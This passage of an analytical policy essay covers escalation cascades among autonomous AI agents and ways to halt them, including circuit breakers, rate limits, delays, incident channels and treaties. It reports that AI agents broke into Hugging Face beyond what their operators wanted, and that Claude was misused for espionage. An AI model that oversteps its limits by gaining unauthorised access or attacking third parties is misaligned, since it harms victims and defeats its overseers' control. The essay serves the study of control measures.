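These agents all went beyond what their operators wanted, but in an earlier campaign the operators intended the attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, at a pace no human team could match, while people stepped in at a few decision points in each campaign. The operators chose to keep this human check, and it protected their interests rather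 than the victims'. Anthropic closed the accounts, notified organisations and contacted the authorities.

### Did any machine strike back?

There is no public evidence that an automated counter-attack followed any of these incidents. Hugging Face's account of its response lists repairs, new credentials, tighter controls and a report to law enforcement. OpenAI shut down tests and models, and the software maintainer only refused. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, the ones METR quotes did not retaliate either. One waited, another assumed the service was overloaded, and a third posted on the message board that its access was gone. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the agents that had coordinated the attack had stopped running more than a day earlier.

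The branching ratio in these incidents was therefore nominally zero. But none of the victims is known to have had an agent with permission to attack anyone, so a higher ratio was very unlikely. American law also generally forbids companies to break into an attacker's computers. The incidents are evidence of how often agents start an incident, but not of how other actors' agents would respond.

Governments may be less restrained, and they publish less. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, told Wired in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would detect cyberattacks and could strike back without a person involved. The agency never confirmed this. Snowden worried that the program might hit a hospital, because attackers route their traffic through innocent countries.

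The only well-documented fight between automated cyber systems was a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven computers defended their own software and attacked each other's for several hours with no human help. The contest showed that such systems could work, but it took place on a closed network under rules that rewarded successful attacks, so it can't show whether the systems would have attacked each other under other conditions.

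Snowden's worry applies closely to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents worked partly through a computer they had taken over, which was run by a third party, a customer of the cloud provider Modal. If Hugging Face had used a program to disable the nearest attacking machine, it could easily have hit that customer first, and the agents would still have had other routes. Hugging Face contacted Modal instead, and the agents lost access to the machine.

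## Ways to halt or slow a cascade

OpenAI and Hugging Face could shut out the agents only after a person had noticed them. Stock and futures exchanges have rules that stop trading automatically, and these rules are the usual model for a military circuit breaker. They have a mixed record even in markets, and they rely on a common authority, which rival states don't have.

### How exchanges stop trading

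A five-second pause in trading ended the fall in E-Mini futures on 6 May 2010. It began because the next batch of waiting orders would have moved the price too far at once. Nobody could have studied the market in that time, but traders' programs had a chance to send new offers to buy. The stock exchanges also had a rule for halting the whole market, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell by a little over 9%.

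US regulators later tightened the market-wide rule and added pauses for single shares. The main rules are now:

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for one share | The price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent five-minute average, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for others | Five-minute pause |
| Market-wide, level 1 | The S&P 500 falls 7% in a day | 15-minute halt |
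| Market-wide, level 2 | It falls 13% | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 3 | It falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The market-wide rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 still closed below the 7% trigger on three of those days, including 16 March, when it closed 12% down. The halts did not reverse falls that had a real cause, but the index never reached the 13% trigger. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. However, the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and it is impossible to know how the market would have moved without the halts.

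A halt can also hasten the selling, because traders who fear being locked in sell before the price reaches the limit, which pushes the price towards it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the rule's fourth day, the index hit the first trigger within a quarter of an hour. It hit the second within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. Because the triggers were only two percentage points apart, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

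Chinese shares were already falling that week, so the rule may be only partly to blame. Statistical evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. In *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), Cho, Russell and colleagues studied daily price limits in Taiwan and found clear evidence that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but only weak evidence that they did so towards the lower limit, where panic selling would appear.

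Separate pauses can also interfere with each other. When US shares fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this while the fund or some of its shares were paused. A pause that protected one security therefore made others harder to price, and some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings.

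### Who would pull the switch

A financial exchange can halt all trading at once because every order passes through its computers, but no body has that kind of control over the systems of hostile actors. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an American army officer and two academics, recognises this as the main obstacle and proposes getting around it with treaties that require a circuit breaker inside every military AI system. An "escalation metric" would combine measures such as the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If it rose too quickly, all the systems would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance kept running so that commanders could see what was happening.

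The proposal does not specify trigger levels or how long a pause would last. Measuring the escalation may be harder than choosing a trigger level, because the sides would count with their own sensors and disagree about what they saw. Suppose the branching ratio is 1.6, each round takes ten seconds and the breaker should trip after 20 hostile acts. On average, the total passes 20 after about 50 seconds, when it reaches around 26. If the holders need another minute to agree that the limit has been passed, the total reaches about 470.

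The officer and his colleagues concede that a breaker could favour an aggressor who achieves the main objective without tripping it. They would let defenders respond proportionately, and they think losing a skirmish is better than starting a large war, though a government that is losing territory may disagree. A breaker could also create a military magnet effect, since a commander who sees the metric approaching its limit has a reason to immediately fire everything planned for the next hour.

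They want the breaker in every system, but a chain can die out without full participation. If holders that stop replying make up a share $f$ of those who would otherwise have replied, the branching ratio falls from $R$ to $R(1-f)$. It drops below 1 when

$$f > 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate how many people need a vaccine. At a ratio of 1.2, about 17% of the potential repliers would have to stop, and at 1.6 about 38%. This is encouraging for a chain that passes through many holders, most of whom have no stake in the conflict. It doesn't help in a fight between two committed enemies. The holders who refuse a breaker are also likely to be the ones most inclined to reply.

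### What a holder can do alone

An actor can slow its own agents without a treaty, but whether it has a reason to depends on which part of the problem the measure changes.

**Delays on retaliation** lengthen each round. Between two holders, a delay on one side is enough to slow the exchange. If Brenna's agent had to wait ten minutes before attacking anything outside its own network, the analyst would have opened the alert about five minutes before the attack could begin, in time to stop it, and Aldia's agent would have had no attack to respond to. Among many holders, a delay is less effective because the chain can continue through holders whose agents respond faster.

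The holder's own gain depends on how sure it is of the culprit. Let $q$ be the probability that the traced party really attacked, $g$ the benefit of hitting the right party at once and $h$ the cost of hitting the wrong one. Suppose that the delay is long enough to establish who did it, and that a share $d$ of the benefit survives the wait. Waiting is then better when

$$d > 1 - \frac{(1-q)\,h}{q\,g}$$

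If $h$ equals $g$ and the holder is 80% sure, it should wait as long as at least three quarters of the benefit will survive. If it is only 50% sure, it should wait even if almost none of the benefit will survive. A delay that makes sense on a network could be fatal for an air defence, because a server in a university will usually still be there tomorrow and a swarm overhead won't. An enemy that learns the length of the delay can also try to finish its attack within it, so the delay should apply to retaliation and the agent should be free to block traffic immediately.

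**Rate limits and force caps** restrict how much an agent can do before someone approves more. With eight observers, a 10% chance that each replies and three acts per reply, the branching ratio is 2.4. Limiting every reply to one act lowers it to 0.8, but if only one of the eight adopts the limit, it falls only to 2.2. A single holder's cap therefore mostly benefits whoever its agent would have attacked by mistake, and the holder gains mainly by avoiding a fight it would have regretted.

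The US directive on autonomous weapons already contains a limit of this kind. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator before continuing. Commanders have a selfish reason to want this limit, because it makes the weapon predictable. A cap on the total number of targets would have a greater drawback for them, since it could restrict an effective defence against a large attack. The natural compromise is to let an operator raise the cap, though operators under enough pressure may do so routinely.

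**Survivable backups** reduce what a holder loses by being struck first. In the strike-threshold model, cutting that loss from 100 to 65 raised the threshold from 20% to 67%. This is the easiest measure to recommend, because the holder benefits whatever its rivals do. Estonia agreed in 2017 to keep copies of its most important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg. When NotPetya wiped the servers that controlled access to Maersk's network, one copy survived in Ghana by luck, because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack.

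But a backup of the records doesn't restore power to a city, and a backup that depends on the same software as the original may fail with it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's warning about purely defensive weapons in a stronger country's hands also applies.

**Independent second sensors** improve the estimate of whether an attack is really coming. An actor benefits from adding one even if no one else does, provided that the reading arrives in time and the sensor doesn't share the first one's errors. The actor also needs a rule that makes its agent wait for the reading. Without that rule, the reading will be useful only for investigating what went wrong.

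In 2000 the United States and Russia signed an agreement to set up a joint centre in Moscow for sharing data on missile launches. Officers from both countries could have checked an alarm together there, but the centre never opened.

### Agreements on incidents

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and in May 1967 a US destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or their weapons, which made it easier for both navies to accept. It did not prevent every deliberate provocation, and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships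 that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union.

Horowitz would like an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes it as a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and suggests building on the existing US-China talks about incidents at sea. The two countries could agree in advance, for example, that a drone circling a ship means it has lost its radio link, not that it is preparing to attack.

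Such an agreement would be useful mainly before and after an incident. Captains could read a signal and change course, but two agents might exchange several attacks before any officer consulted the rules. The closest equivalent would be a signal that agents themselves send and recognise, perhaps to report a malfunction and ask the other side to hold its fire. It would have to be automatic, since none of Payne's models ever reported, unprompted, that an escalation had been accidental. It would also have to be hard to abuse, because an attacker could send the same signal to gain a few seconds.

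About 60 countries have endorsed the nonbinding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. As of late 2024, neither China nor Russia had endorsed it. Under one provision, states should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is the right ability to have, but a state can claim to have it without proving that its staff would notice the problem in time.

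Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement brought in China, but it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, reported an agreement that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). "SI" (superintelligence) is the Trump administration's name for AI. China's state news agency spoke in much more general terms about keeping AI under human control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted the next day that the White House had not yet released its own account of the meeting.

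Even Bessent's version of the promise covers only "major" military actions, and disabling a scanning machine, or three servers in reply, would hardly count as one. The promise would cover the last step of the exchange between Aldia and Brenna, but by then the people who were supposed to decide would have had about half a minute.

### The US-China incident channel

The two governments have also promised to warn each other. After a summit in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no start date, definition of a qualifying incident or rule about what each side would share.

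By late November, neither the US nor China had announced that the channel was in operation. On 10 November, Bessent had described it as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. He expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the talks, which would also cover how to test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that another summit was likely in December, at the G20 meeting in Miami.

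In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, listed some of what the channel still needs. Each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need dedicated technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

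Triolo's first condition is the hardest to meet quickly. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, the Americans would have had nothing to report through the channel during that time. Incident reporting and live monitoring inside companies matter more than the channel itself, because each side can share only what it knows.

Crisis communication also requires the other side to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks the AI channel could stay useful in periods of tension, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Both governments have reasons to withhold details, because a full report of how an agent broke into a system would also show the other side how to do it.

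The channel connects only two governments, but agents from many countries can cause incidents in many others. VOA mentions that, after the Hugging Face attack, Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally and can easily call Washington. A smaller state without that relationship would benefit from a channel open to any government, but nobody has agreed to build one.

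### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol within one year. A group of government experts had recently agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but had not decided whether the rules should be binding.

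Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The United States had proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise under which governments will spend two years working on an instrument whose legal status remains open. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

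In December 2026 there was an agreed process but no legally binding treaty text. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In the 1990s, countries that wanted to ban landmines left a similar process and wrote their own treaty. The United States never ratified it, but over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stocks, so a treaty can influence a country that stays outside it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would be a slower form of protection. Members' agents might stop passing on a chain of attacks, but two non-members could still fight each other at full speed.

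The talks also focus mainly on dangers other than cascades. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the central questions as whether such weapons can distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and leave somebody accountable. A swarm could meet all three requirements and still fire on another swarm because of a glint of sunlight. An agent that disables servers may not even count as a lethal weapon.

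### A ban or smaller steps

Altmann and Sauer want a binding ban because they think the speed of autonomous weapons undermines stability. It would prohibit deploying and using weapons that select and attack targets without human control, but not the underlying technology, much as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers did not cover other lasers. They reject three weaker options. A moratorium would be too easy to break, since civilian research would continue. A code of conduct based on humanitarian law would do nothing for stability. An agreement among the leading powers to keep swarms apart and exclude targets such as nuclear weapons would address escalation, but they think no state with such weapons would accept the military disadvantage.

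That last objection seems to count even more heavily against a ban, which would require states to give up all autonomous attacks, not just the most dangerous ones. Altmann and Sauer answer that in 2017 no state had yet gained much from these weapons, so all of them had relatively little to give up. That argument is much less persuasive nine years later. An agreement to keep swarms a certain distance apart now looks more realistic than a ban, and satellites or radar could at least check the distance.

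A ban on autonomous weapons is hard to verify because autonomy may be only a software setting. Two otherwise identical drones can have different settings, and an owner can switch autonomy back on minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer therefore propose investigating suspicious attacks after they happen. Every relevant weapon would carry a "glass box" that securely records sensor data and the commands exchanged between the weapon and its operators. If others suspected a violation, the owner would hand the encrypted record to an international organisation.

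A glass box could show that nobody had approved an attack, but it would less reliably show whether a person who approved one understood the decision, since an operator who accepts 50 targets a minute still leaves a legal record. A state could also claim that the enemy had destroyed the box. The evidence would arrive after the fighting, so the system would mainly work by deterring violations. In the delegation game, a holder that removes its human check gains one point whatever its rival does. If investigators would catch one violation in four, the punishment must take away more than four points to deter it, which is more than the three points that mutual restraint is worth. Other states would have to impose that punishment on a government that may have just won a war.

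Horowitz makes a less ambitious proposal. He favours *confidence-building measures*, a Cold War term for steps such as talks, shared norms and notifications that help adversaries avoid a war neither wants. He argues that rivals have a common interest in preventing accidents, but does not claim that these measures would solve the problem. He cites the 2024 nuclear statement as an example of what the United States and China can agree on.

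Which approach is better depends largely on which version of the delegation game applies. If a misfire is harmful enough that each side would keep its human check as long as the other did, the problem is a lack of trust. Talks that raise a government's confidence that its rival will keep the check from 40% to 60% could then be enough, as they would be with the misfire values of 1.5 and 0.5 used earlier. If each side does better by removing the check whatever its rival does, better information would not change that decision, and only a rule with inspection and penalties would help. Nuclear command is probably closer to the first case, and fast cyber defence to the second.

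The countries whose agreement matters most have refused a binding treaty, so the smaller steps are the ones that could be in place within a year or two. These steps also don't prevent a later ban. Records designed to explain accidents to a rival would contain much of what a glass box needs.

### Agents that no government controls

None of these agreements directly binds a company, an armed group or a person with a laptop. For agents that run on a company's hosted model, the company can act as a kind of exchange, because it sees the requests and can slow or suspend an account or cut off every copy at once. OpenAI shut down its tests within six hours of the decisive alarm, and Anthropic closed the accounts of the spying campaign it found in 2025. This works best when the provider and the victim have the same interests. In a war, a provider would face pressure from its own government to keep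 some customers connected.

A provider cannot shut down a model that somebody has downloaded. Open-weight models trail the most capable models by roughly half a year on cyber skills, so after that time others can privately run agents with similar skills that the provider cannot stop.

A downloaded model still needs a computer and a network connection, and other companies often own both. A cloud provider can switch off a rented machine, and Hugging Face got this kind of help from Modal. Such shutdowns are less useful against an owner who keeps the hardware at home or an agent that keeps moving between hijacked computers.

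Identification would help others tell which agents are friendly. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests to websites with a cryptographic key since 2025, and the network company Cloudflare lets sites check such signatures. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose systems that tie agents to a responsible person or company, along with ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. Undoing an action would work for a payment but not for physical damage such as a burnt-out transformer.

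An attacker can leave its agents unsigned, but signing would still let a network give unsigned agents slower service and fewer permissions without having to prove they are hostile. A signature shows only which key was used, so a hijacked agent would still look legitimate, and Corra could frame Brenna more convincingly by stealing one of Brenna's keys.

Networks can limit how fast every participant acts. In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed restricting each computer to about one new contact per second. Ordinary users would hardly notice, but a worm that tries hundreds of machines a second would spread far more slowly. This should help against agents that spread or attack in large numbers. But the five-holder chain that began with Corra involved only a handful of hostile acts in twelve seconds, and a limit of one per second would have let all of them through.

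People have sometimes stopped a fast program from outside. In May 2017, while the WannaCry worm was encrypting computers around the world, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered an unused web address he had found in its code. The worm checked that address before spreading and stopped if it got a response, which Hutchins did not know when he registered it. An open-weight agent has no such switch unless its owner adds one, and it may be able to work around a blocked route, which WannaCry could not do.

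Liability encourages precautions before an attack by making those responsible pay for harm to others. From 9 December 2026, European Union countries must apply new product liability rules that cover software but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a badly tested security agent could therefore face claims that a hobbyist who shared the underlying model as free and open-source software would not.

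The effect will be strongest on holders who are easy to find and have money. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage by mistake. A firm with a 60% chance of being identified and made to pay expects to lose $6 million, a sum that would pay for a good deal of testing. An anonymous user with savings of $50,000 and a 5% chance of being caught expects to lose at most $2,500. Against such users, defenders have to rely on blocking, backups and the owner of the next computer along the route.
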